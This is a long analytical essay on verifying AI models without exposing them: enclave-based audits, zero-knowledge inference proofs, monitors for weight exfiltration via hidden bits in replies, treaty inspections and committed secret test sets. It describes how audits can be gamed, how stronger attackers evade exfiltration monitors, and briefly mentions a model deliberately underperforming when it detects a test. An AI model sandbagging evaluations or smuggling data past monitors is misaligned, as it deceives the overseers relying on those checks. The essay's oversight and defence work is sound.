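*Attestable Audit* (Imamura 2026) starts from a more general weakness of attestation. An outsider can build open-source software, hash it and compare the result with the hash that the hardware signed. If the software is closed, the outsider has to get the expected hash from the developer, so a match shows only that the developer's chosen program is running. That program could still contain a backdoor. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble made essentially the same point in 2004 when they argued that a hash identifies a program but does not show that it has any desirable property.

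Imamura fills the gap with two certificates, each signed by protected hardware. Suppose Larkfield wants to keep the source code of its chat service secret but show that it doesn't store customers' prompts. One enclave compiles the code and certifies

(*h*, *k*, *m*),

where *h* is the hash of the source code, *k* is the hash of the build settings and *m* is the hash of the finished program. Another enclave runs an agreed set of checks on the source code and certifies

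(*h*, *k*, checks, verdict).

The customer confirms that *h* and *k* are the same in both certificates and that the machine answering the prompts reports *m*. The verdict therefore applies to the running program, although the customer has seen neither the program nor its source code. The compiler and the checking tools must be public, because otherwise the customer would need to trust whoever supplied their hashes.

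The prototype produces the audit certificate but doesn't test the whole chain. It runs a syntax check and Bandit, a security scanner, on a Python script inside Intel SGX, then signs the findings together with the script's hash. Imamura describes a version for model weights but doesn't build it. A GPU enclave would certify the weight file's score on a benchmark, such as one for resistance to malicious prompts. An open-source server would hash the weights as it loaded them and report the hash in its own attestation.

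For the weights alone, this adds little to the design of Schnabl and colleagues, which already links a score to a hash. It seems more useful for the closed software around a model. Larkfield could serve the weights that passed the audit but change the hidden instructions that come before each conversation, or switch off a filter that blocks dangerous answers, and the model's hash would stay the same. The audit would have to cover the whole service to rule this out, and Imamura's chain offers a way to do that without publishing the code.

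### Trusting the chip maker

An outsider who accepts a signed audit no longer has to trust Larkfield, but does have to trust the company that made the hardware. According to Song (2026) in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the company's root keys, its firmware, and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are indirect leaks such as timing. Song also notes that attestation ties a scheme to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's or Amazon's own AI chips. Under a treaty between the United States and China, Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to accept an American company's signature as proof.

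Imamura acknowledges that physical attacks on current protected hardware have extracted the keys that sign attestations, which makes it possible to forge them. He therefore recommends that neither the developer nor anyone else with a reason to cheat should host the machine. He suggests cloud companies as hosts because they keep strangers away from their hardware. That would help, but the largest cloud companies also build AI models or own stakes in companies that do, so a regulator might prefer to keep the machine in its own building or at a university.

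Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each outsider can choose which signature to believe. To fool an outsider, a forger would then have to break the hardware that outsider trusts. But Larkfield would have to send its weights to every machine, and a flaw in any machine could expose them. Using several kinds of hardware makes sense for a public test of an open model, but one well-guarded machine is probably better for Larkfield.

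When researchers find a flaw in the hardware, its maker revokes the affected version, and old certificates stop passing the checks. Larkfield would then have to repeat the audit on repaired hardware, which it can do only if it still has the model. A registry that relies on audit certificates therefore also needs retention proofs.

The upload has a longer-lasting weakness because the 2025 prototype sets up its encrypted channel with Curve25519, an older method that a large quantum computer could break. Anyone who records Larkfield's upload could decrypt the weights years later. If a signature scheme fails, someone can sign the old log again with a new scheme, but Larkfield can't take back a recorded upload. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real implementation could use post-quantum encryption. It should do so if the model is worth stealing.

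### Replacing the chip with a proof

Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers, which remove the need to trust the hardware, have become much faster to produce. VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, proves about 110 tokens per second from the same model on a single H100 GPU, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

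That still takes much more computation than running the model normally. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports an overhead of about 72 times per GPU, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. Each request of 1,024 tokens needs a proof of about 19 megabytes, which takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads.

These overheads are acceptable for an audit. One H100 would take about 26 hours to prove a test of 10,000 questions, each filling the 1,024 tokens. The auditor would receive 188 gigabytes of proofs and need about 47 hours to check them on one machine. FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply made no measurable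 difference to the speed.

FlashProve's more serious limits are on what it can test. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, too few for a hacking exercise in which a model works for hours. It also supports only mixture-of-experts models, which use part of their network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

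FlashProve also proves a stand-in for the model, which uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial services use floating-point arithmetic and usually some randomness. According to Solberg, the stand-in's next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Small differences add up over a long reply, and Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the whole-number model at every position. An audit with FlashProve therefore has the same weakness as an audit of a compressed model, unless Larkfield also serves customers the whole-number version.

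Song tries to prove the ordinary floating-point computation instead, by checking random samples of it. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the share that could be skipped to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The largest full model Song reports proving has 4 billion weights, far fewer than Larkfield's.

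Protected hardware also lets an auditor keep the questions secret from the developer. With a zero-knowledge proof, Larkfield has to run the model itself, so it sees every question. For now, proofs look suitable for short tests that the auditor uses once, and protected hardware for almost everything else.

### Who chooses the test

Neither method stops Larkfield from taking many tests and publishing the best result. Suppose a regulator requires a score of 60% on a 500-question safety test, and Larkfield's model would handle 58% of all such questions correctly. The model has about a 20% chance of passing by luck. If Larkfield takes ten versions with different questions, its chance of passing at least one rises to about 89%, and every certificate would be genuine.

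Imamura recognises this problem and says that whoever relies on the certificate should specify the audit in advance. That seems right, and the regulator should also limit the number of attempts. The public log helps a little. In the 2025 protocol, the enclave posts its first statement before it receives the model, so an abandoned audit would leave an entry with no result. But the entry wouldn't identify the model, and the log can't record rehearsals on Larkfield's own computers.

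Larkfield could also design the model specifically to pass the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* shows how this could work for an insurer that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. The insurer gets the audit data in advance and puts it in the training set with the correct answers. It also adds slightly altered copies of each audit example, labelled "deny". A decision tree trained on this data gives correct answers on the audit and denies nearly everyone else. The insurer can then honestly prove, in zero knowledge, that it trained the model on the data it committed to and that the model passed.

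In experiments, this kind of attack produced models with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. A similar attack made a model look almost perfectly fair in the audit when it was almost maximally unfair outside it. Standard statistical tests didn't detect the fake training data. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least partly vulnerable, often because they allowed public test data or didn't specify when the developer would see the test data.

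The main experiments used decision trees, and the results for neural networks were only preliminary. Still, a language model that has memorised a leaked answer key would fool an audit in much the same way. The attack should work equally well against protected hardware, because a signed score also covers only the questions in the test. Schnabl and colleagues used public benchmarks in their prototype, which was fine for measuring speed but would not be suitable for a real audit.

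The remedy is to fix the order of events: the developer commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh questions, and only then does anyone run the test. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most *t* and accepts any model that scores *t* + δ or better on *n* fresh questions. A model whose true error rate is above *t* + 2δ then passes with probability at most

2e^(−2*n*δ²).

With 10,000 questions and δ at 2 percentage points, this probability is below 1 in 1,000. With only 500 questions, the same confidence requires a δ of almost 9 points, so the auditor could rule out only models more than about 17 points worse than the target. The formula is somewhat pessimistic, but 500 questions are clearly too few for a close decision.

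The 2025 protocol already sends the model to the enclave before the test, which is the right order. It also makes questions easier to reuse, because the developer learns only the score. But its guarantee covers only questions from the same source as the sample, and nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask a chatbot. The guarantee also doesn't help if the model detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

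### What a court could still obtain

An auditor that never held the weights can't produce them, even if a court orders it to. It may still have to hand over its questions, test code, emails with Larkfield and the result. This is better than giving the auditor a copy, which would create another target for subpoenas and thieves. Larkfield should still avoid giving the auditor a contractual right to the weights, because many American courts treat a legal right to obtain a document as "control" over it, and the auditor might have to exercise that right.

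The company that hosts the enclave has only encrypted data, as long as the protection works. If a government ordered it to load altered software, the hashes would change and Larkfield could refuse to upload the model. An order requiring the hardware maker to sign a false statement would be more dangerous, because Larkfield's checks would then pass. It's unclear whether American law allows such an order. With the hardware used in the 2025 prototype, Amazon is both the maker and the host, so a government would have to pressure only one company. Using another company's chips in Amazon's data centre would at least split those roles between two companies.

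Larkfield still has the original file and can produce a copy, so the audit gives it no technical defence against an order to do so. But Larkfield could offer an audit in place of a copy. For example, an opponent's expert could write code that searches the weights for a memorised book and run it in an enclave that releases only the findings. A judge who thought a full copy would be disproportionate might accept this. Schnabl and colleagues imagine a similar use, in which the operator of a self-driving car proves in court after an accident that the model driving it had passed an audit.

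The opponent could reasonably object that experts usually explore, look at odd results and change their approach, which is hard to do through a channel that releases one number at a time. Releasing more detail from the enclave would help the expert but protect the weights less. An agreed series of runs, with a neutral expert approving each output, seems a workable but slow compromise.

Compelled disclosure could also partly fix selective reporting. A customer sees only the certificates that Larkfield publishes, but a litigant can ask for the results of every audit it ran, including failures and private rehearsals, and Larkfield would have to answer truthfully. A developer that expects lawsuits may therefore run fewer tests, which would be bad for safety. Regulators could reduce this incentive by making certain audits compulsory.

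The enclave erases everything when it shuts down, which protects secrecy but leaves no transcripts to examine if someone disputes the score. The only remedy is to run the audit again, which requires the developer to have kept the model and the auditor to have kept the test code, the questions and the settings that control randomness in the model's output. If a lawsuit is already likely when the audit takes place, it would be safer to have the enclave encrypt the transcripts and save them before it shuts down.

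## Checking that weights stay in declared data centres

An agreement between countries to monitor how each other's most powerful models are used would achieve little if somebody could run a copy elsewhere. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart therefore suggest confining a model's weights to the data centre that trained it, or to a few other registered sites, and monitoring those sites closely. They rate this as moderately feasible and one to five years away. The security would have to hold against insiders working for the country that operates the site, which is much harder than keeping out ordinary thieves.

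Confining weights to declared data centres is probably the most promising way to know where a model is running. The best-studied way for weights to leak is through the text that a model sends to its users, and current methods could slow such a leak so that it takes months or years at a site with moderate traffic. These methods don't address weights carried out on a drive or copied before the inspectors arrived.

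### Why exclusivity is harder than retention

A retention test can't show that the weights exist nowhere else, because a second copy doesn't change any of Larkfield's answers. To rule out a second copy, an inspector would have to search every computer and drive in the world, or know every way out of the site and watch all of them.

Monitoring also has to begin before the weights exist. If inspectors arrive a year after training, even perfect monitoring from then on cannot show whether the weights left the declared data centres during that first year. Larkfield would need to train its next model under supervision, and inspectors could probably never get more than weak assurance about its existing models.

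Weights can leave a data centre through developers' computers, backups, stolen hardware, and indirect signals such as the timing of messages. Larkfield can block or restrict many of these routes, but a model that serves customers has to send them replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how much of a model could be smuggled out in those replies.

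### Recomputing the replies

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then uses random numbers to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can work out which token the model should have picked, so hidden data shows up as a departure from the expected text. Rinberg and colleagues' system works in four steps:

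1. A gateway logs every prompt, reply and seed.
2. An isolated verification server chooses a random sample of replies, which an attacker can't predict.
3. The server runs each prompt and reply through a trusted copy of the model. A single pass covers every position in the reply, so checking takes much less computation than writing the reply did.
4. The server scores each token by how likely an honest machine would be to produce it with that seed, and flags those with very low scores.

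The server can't require an exact match. GPUs round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how busy they are, so two uncompromised machines occasionally produce different tokens. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, this affected about 2% of tokens.

Counting the tokens that the server would accept gives a bound on leakage. If it would accept *A* tokens at some position, a hidden message can carry at most log₂*A* bits there. Two acceptable tokens allow one bit and a single one allows none, so if 2% of positions have two and the rest have one, the average is at most 0.02 bits per token. Without checks, a token from a vocabulary of about 152,000 could carry 17 bits. The bound holds however the attacker hides the data, as long as the attacker wants to avoid being flagged.

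Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest, the checks limited possible information leakage to under 0.5% of the maximum, or a little under 0.1 bits per token.

The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract gives "< 10⁻²", or below 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. The second is almost certainly right, because the graphs plot the rate in percent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) also gives the rate as 1 in 10,000. The rate counts only honest tokens that the server labels "dangerous". The server may label up to another 0.5% "suspicious", a milder category for tokens that are unlikely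 but that the model still ranked near the top.

### How long a leak would take

The time needed to leak a whole model is

days = model size / (daily traffic × share that can carry hidden data).

Suppose a 1-terabyte model sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. Without checks, an attacker who controlled all that traffic could leak the model in one day. If checks limit hidden data to 0.5% of the traffic, or 5 gigabytes a day, the leak would take 200 days. Larkfield's 2-terabyte model would take 400 days at the same rate. By then Larkfield may have replaced the model, and its security staff would have had more than a year to find the intruder.

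However, the checks limit the leak per token, so a busier site can leak faster. Cankaya and colleagues considered a site with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 bits per token, the hidden channel carries 40 megabits per second, enough to move 1 terabyte in under three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully occupied and that the attacker controls every reply, but it shows that an inspector shouldn't assume the 200-day figure applies to every site.

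An inspector should also do the calculation for the smallest version of the model worth stealing. If a compressed copy a quarter of the size works nearly as well, a transfer that would have taken 200 days takes 50. A cap on total outgoing traffic would let the inspector calculate a minimum transfer time for each site. Rinberg and colleagues note that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its weights.

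Even a small random sample of replies can be enough to include some with hidden data. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, 460 random checks will almost certainly include at least one of them, as with missing blocks in a retention test. Including at least 100 such replies with 99% confidence takes about 12,460 checks, which is still very few for a large service.

### From suspicious tokens to an alarm

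A false-positive rate of 0.01% per token is still too high for an automatic alarm. In a later experiment, 250 honest replies from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, so this rate would produce about seven false flags. Rinberg and colleagues let each operator decide how to combine flags into an alarm.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tried the simplest policy, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 replies and completely missed the simpler of two attacks. This result doesn't count against the 2025 bound on how much can leak, because the bound doesn't depend on any particular alarm.

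Their alternative adds up evidence across replies. It gives more weight to a mismatch where the expected token was well ahead of its rivals, since rounding rarely overturns a clear lead. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*).

Here *A* is 1 if the reply contains a mismatch of the chosen kind and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and λ controls how much each reply changes the score. The monitor sets λ from earlier replies only. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 5, a reply with a mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it.

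If the server is honest, this factor averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different standard for what counts as a clear lead. The chance of a bad estimate of *q* adds up to another 0.5%, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 1%. This assumes that the prompts, the model and the equipment stay the same as during calibration, so an operator who changes any of them may have to calibrate again.

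Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested two attackers, of whom only the stronger knew the seed. They resampled the replies into 1,000 streams of 250 for each test:

| Model | Weaker attacker: median replies before alarm | Stronger attacker: streams caught at the highest rate tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% |

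The monitor caught the weaker attacker in every stream and never raised a false alarm. It almost always missed the stronger attacker on the last two models, both of which use a mixture-of-experts design. Honest copies of these two models disagreed on about 1.7% of tokens, compared with about 0.5% for the other two, which made real attacks harder to distinguish from noise. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to show that the architecture is the cause. If the pattern holds, inspectors would struggle to catch strong attackers on many of the largest models, which use this design.

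The missed attacks were slow. The fastest one on Qwen3-30B-A3B carried about 0.03 bits per token. At four bytes of text per token, 1,000 gigabytes a day is 250 billion tokens, which would carry just under 1 gigabyte of hidden data. A 1-terabyte model would take almost three years to leak.

This is reassuring for the weights but not for small secrets, because no limit on data volume will stop a 32-byte encryption key from getting out. If Larkfield stores an encrypted backup outside the declared sites, leaking the key is as bad as leaking the model. An inspector should therefore count an encrypted backup as a copy of the weights.

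The most useful improvement would be to make untampered machines produce identical results. Any mismatch would then be evidence of tampering or a fault, and the hidden channel would almost disappear. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released software in April 2026 that gives exactly repeatable results for a large production model, apparently with little loss of speed. A treaty could require similar software at declared sites.

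### When the developer is the suspect

Rinberg and colleagues designed their system for a company defending itself against an intruder, so they could assume that its logs and verification server were trustworthy. Under a treaty, the company or its government might be the one smuggling out the weights. An inspector would need logs that the company can't falsify, and the company would want to be sure that the inspector can't use those logs to steal its secrets.

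Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends the inspector only the hashes, while the developer stores the messages. The inspector can later pick any hash and require the developer to produce the matching message. A separate secure facility then reruns the computation to check that the declared model produced it. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

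The device also overwrites unused fields in the data packets and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither the fields nor the timing can carry a hidden signal. Some of the overwritten fields need random values, which the two sides generate together so that neither side can control them. Optical splitters, which passively copy the light in a fibre, let each side check what the other's equipment is doing without having to trust a processor that the other supplied.

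Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, a low price for something a treaty might depend on. The design assumes the site has no other connection to the outside, such as radio transmitters or signals over the power lines, so inspectors would also have to monitor the building.

The data centre that reruns the computation also needs the weights, and both sides have to trust it. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order". Putting it inside the declared site would avoid another copy elsewhere, but the developer's government would then control the building. Both sides might find a data centre in a neutral country easier to trust, but it would be one more place to guard.

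### What chips can attest

The idea of logging snapshots of weights on AI chips goes back to a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Such logs would also help a registry. Most of the work since then has been further proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight plans for international AI agreements. Four included cryptographic proof of training, and three included rerunning declared work. In April 2026, Ansari still counted proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

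Scher and Thiergart describe a newer version, in which a secure processor next to each AI chip saves the snapshots inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In November 2024, they thought engineers could design and test one such system in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Even a finished system would provide little evidence that the weights are only in declared data centres, because snapshots show which monitored chips have held the weights, and a smuggled copy would run on unmonitored chips.

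Today's chips can sign a hash of the software or weights they have loaded. Nvidia's H100 also has counters that track calculations, memory use and traffic to other chips. Ansari considers these counters weak evidence against someone determined to cheat, because they are debugging tools that firmware can access. Tamper-resistant meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

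An inspector could also work out roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places, since a reply can't travel faster than light. But anyone who extracted the chip's private key could reply from somewhere else. The method also locates only the chip, and the inspector needs to know where the weights file is.

The methods ready now are cruder. Cloud companies already keep billing records and measure power use. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but according to Ansari, nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

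*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated another 20 mechanisms, which apply to running finished models, and found that 15 already have a commercial basis. None was adequate against a state-level operator, the adversary that matters most for a treaty. For now, inspectors would have to rely mainly on physical access.

Existing rules on reporting computing power don't fill the gap. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Britain's approach is voluntary. Ansari found that all three set thresholds for training but not for running the finished model. An inspector could therefore know exactly how much computation went into Larkfield's model without knowing how many copies are in use.

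### Copies at undeclared sites

If a copy of the weights left the declared data centres, it would be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the amount of hardware needed to violate an AI agreement falls, finding hidden computers is the part of the agreement that would fail first. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI identified the sites of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it traced 15.7 million of them to their owners.

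Larkfield's model would fit on two servers with eight B200 chips each. A company serving millions of people would need far more, but a government could get a lot of use out of a few private copies. Inspectors therefore can't count on noticing a stolen model once it is running, and have to stop the weights from leaving the declared data centre.

People may be a better source of evidence than satellites, because somebody has to install a hidden copy and keep it working. Scher and Thiergart think countries could set up whistleblower programmes and staff interviews within a year. Both work only if witnesses believe they will be safe, so Scher and Thiergart suggest offering asylum to whistleblowers and holding the interviews in neutral places.

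### Inspectors, secrets and seizure

To check every exit, inspectors need to see the building, its cables and much of its equipment. A company may reasonably suspect them of looking for trade secrets, and its government may suspect them of spying. These worries have blocked agreements before. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

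Under the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories, but couldn't enter the factories or look inside the vehicles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, uses this as a precedent for monitoring a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside. The draft also allows inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites. If inspectors can't rule out prohibited work, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

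The precedent is weaker for weights than for missiles, because a drive holding Larkfield's whole model fits in a pocket. Guards would probably have to search everyone leaving and destroy old drives on site. Inspectors would also need to go inside at least once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and installing cameras to show whether anyone moves the chips. Scher and Thiergart would also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

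Keeping weights in declared data centres also makes it easier for a government to seize everything at once. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) points out that the country where a data centre stands, the operator's home country and the users' countries may all claim authority over it. The host country has an advantage because it can send police. These proposals don't analyse seizure by a host state, so what it would gain has to be inferred.

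The police could take the disks, the running machines and the verification server, which has its own copy of the weights. If Larkfield had encrypted the disks and kept the keys abroad, the disks alone would be of little use to them, but the running machines would still have the weights in memory. The police would also find the archive of messages that the developer must keep for inspectors, which may contain years of customers' private conversations. A court could demand the same archive without seizing anything, so a treaty should say how soon the developer may delete it.

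If a government seized the declared site and the only copy of the weights was there, Larkfield would lose its own model. A second site in another country would protect against that but would give a second government the chance to seize the weights. A seizure is at least hard to hide, because inspectors would know within minutes that their cameras had stopped working, whereas they might never learn that someone had secretly copied the weights.

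## Keeping evaluation data secret but checkable

An outside evaluator also needs to keep its test questions secret, because leaked questions can spoil a test or be dangerous in themselves. But if the evaluator never shows anyone the questions, no one else can tell whether the test was fair or whether the evaluator dropped some questions after seeing the results.

The technical part of this problem is mostly solved. An evaluator can use a short hash to fix a test in advance, and can run the test without showing it to the developer. Making a heavily redacted report checkable is harder. American law also seems to give safety-test records little protection from a subpoena.

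### What each side hides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, define the problem with sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to hide and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ be the same things the other way round. A mutual privacy problem exists when both pairs overlap:

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅.

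| Information | Why its holder hides it | Why the other side wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and other internals (owner) | They are valuable to thieves and rivals | They allow more powerful tests |
| Exact model version (owner) | The owner may gain by swapping versions | The results should apply to the product on sale |
| Version without safeguards (owner) | It will help with harmful requests | It shows the most the model can do |
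| Test questions (evaluator) | The owner could train on them | The owner may want to monitor the evaluator |
| Methods and metrics (evaluator) | The owner could tune the model to them | The owner could help improve the test |

Bucknall and colleagues compare the last row to the Volkswagen case, in which cars detected the official emissions test and changed their behaviour. An AI developer would hardly need to build in such detection, since it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout.

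Evaluators commonly test a closed model through an interface on the developer's own servers, so the developer can read every question. Some developers offer customers "zero data retention", but it's unclear whether evaluators get it or could verify it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private one. Evaluators also have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary, because a developer that dislikes their terms can refuse the test.

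One objection is that secrecy makes tests worse, because the developer knows its model best. Anthropic said in 2023 that it could have helped an outside audit find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the auditor's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, even if the evaluators then have to rediscover some things. That seems right for a test that decides whether a model may be released, but for exploratory work the developer's help may matter more than secrecy.

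### Two double-blind pilots

In 2024, staff from Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, rehearsed an evaluation in which neither side would see the other's secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the staff used GPT-2, an old language model, and five rows of a biology dataset as public stand-ins for the secrets. Each side also supplied a fake version of its material so a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real thing. Both sides then read and approved the code before it ran on protected hardware.

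The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

The first such test with real secrets came in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind let outsiders test a commercial Gemini model inside protected hardware on Google's cloud. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own. The evaluators couldn't see the weights,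 and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the replies. The announcements give no scores, so the main result is that separate organisations were able to run the test.

The choice of host was a weakness. Google ran both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on the hardware to keep their questions from Google. A more suspicious evaluator could insist on another company's cloud, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor's data centre.

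The protocol in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) lets either side launch and pay for the protected machine. It also lets each side redact parts of its code before the other side approves it. Redaction could hide the model's architecture, but the evaluator then can't check that the redacted code doesn't copy the questions, and has to rely on the machine to block every output except the agreed results.

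### Committing to a test before running it

Keeping the questions from Larkfield doesn't stop the evaluator from cheating. An evaluator with a grudge could throw out the questions that Larkfield's model answered well, or quietly change the answer key. A commitment prevents this:

1. The evaluator writes the questions, answers and scoring rules, and gives each question its own salt, a long random string.
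2. It hashes each question together with its answer and salt, joins the hashes in a Merkle tree and publishes the root, along with a hash of the scoring rules.
3. It runs the test.
4. It later reveals the questions, answers and salts, and anyone can recompute the root.

Like the random string in Larkfield's committed answer key, the salt stops outsiders from guessing short answers. Without it, an outsider needs at most four guesses to find a four-option answer, and a laptop can try all 100,000 five-digit answers in less than a second. A random 32-byte salt multiplies the possibilities by 2²⁵⁶. Each question needs a different salt, because revealing a shared one would expose all the other answers to guessing.

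Opening the commitment makes the questions public, which spoils them for future tests. The evaluator can avoid most of this damage by opening only a sample. Suppose the test has 500 questions, and after the test an outsider picks 50 at random. The evaluator reveals those 50 with the model's replies, plus nine hashes for each to connect it to the root, and keeps the other 450 secret. If the evaluator had altered 25 of the 500 questions or answers, the sample would include at least one of them about 93% of the time.

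A commitment can't show that the questions were any good. The evaluator could also commit to ten different tests and open the one that suits it, so it should announce in advance which commitment belongs to which test.

### Publishing the hashed answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed an early scheme with a different aim, which was to let anyone test a model on dangerous topics without publishing the answers. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers. An auditor sends the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. The auditor compares the hashes, without reading any answers, and keeps the questions on which enough experts' hashes match. It publishes these questions with the hashed answers. A developer then asks its model the questions, hashes the replies and counts the matches.

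In this scheme, the salt is the question. This stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashed guesses for every question, but the attacker knows the salt and can still guess the answer to a single question. A secret salt would prevent this, but developers could no longer check their own answers. Bricman therefore relies on a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one guess per minute on one processor core. At that rate, an attacker would need at most four minutes to find a four-option answer. Finding a five-digit answer could take up to 69 days on one core, or 100 minutes on a thousand cores.

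Answers therefore have to be obscure. They also have to be exact, because changing one character changes the whole hash. The standard name of a chemical might work, but a language model can make guessing much more efficient, as Bricman recognised. If the right chemical is among a model's first hundred guesses, an attacker can find it in under two hours. The scheme also can't detect a model that hides what it knows.

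These limits seem too severe for the most dangerous topics, especially as models get better at guessing. The later pilots kept the questions secret as well as the answers, so outsiders can't try to guess the answers. But a developer can no longer download the test and run it alone.

### FrontierMath and nuclear secrets

Custody of test data also depends on who paid for it. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems from the research group Epoch AI. After announcing it in November 2024, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 core problems. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models but couldn't share the problems without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch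 also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's involvement.

OpenAI had promised not to train on the material, but only in a "verbal agreement", according to a reply from Epoch to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Neither account contains evidence that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders couldn't check, and other developers didn't have the same access to the material.

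The holdout set provides only a rough check. If a model's true score is about 70% on both sets, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 14 points between the 50 holdout problems and the other 250, so a smaller advantage from seeing the solutions would be hard to detect. OpenAI also had the statements of the holdout problems, so it could have paid mathematicians to solve them. Withholding the statements as well would have been much safer.

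FrontierMath also shows why an evaluator needs a way to correct a committed test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A commitment to the original answer key would have proved that Epoch hadn't changed the key, but not that the key was correct. After a correction like this, an evaluator should publish a new commitment, keep the old one, and reveal the changed entries to an independent mathematician, so that an honest correction can be distinguished from tampering.

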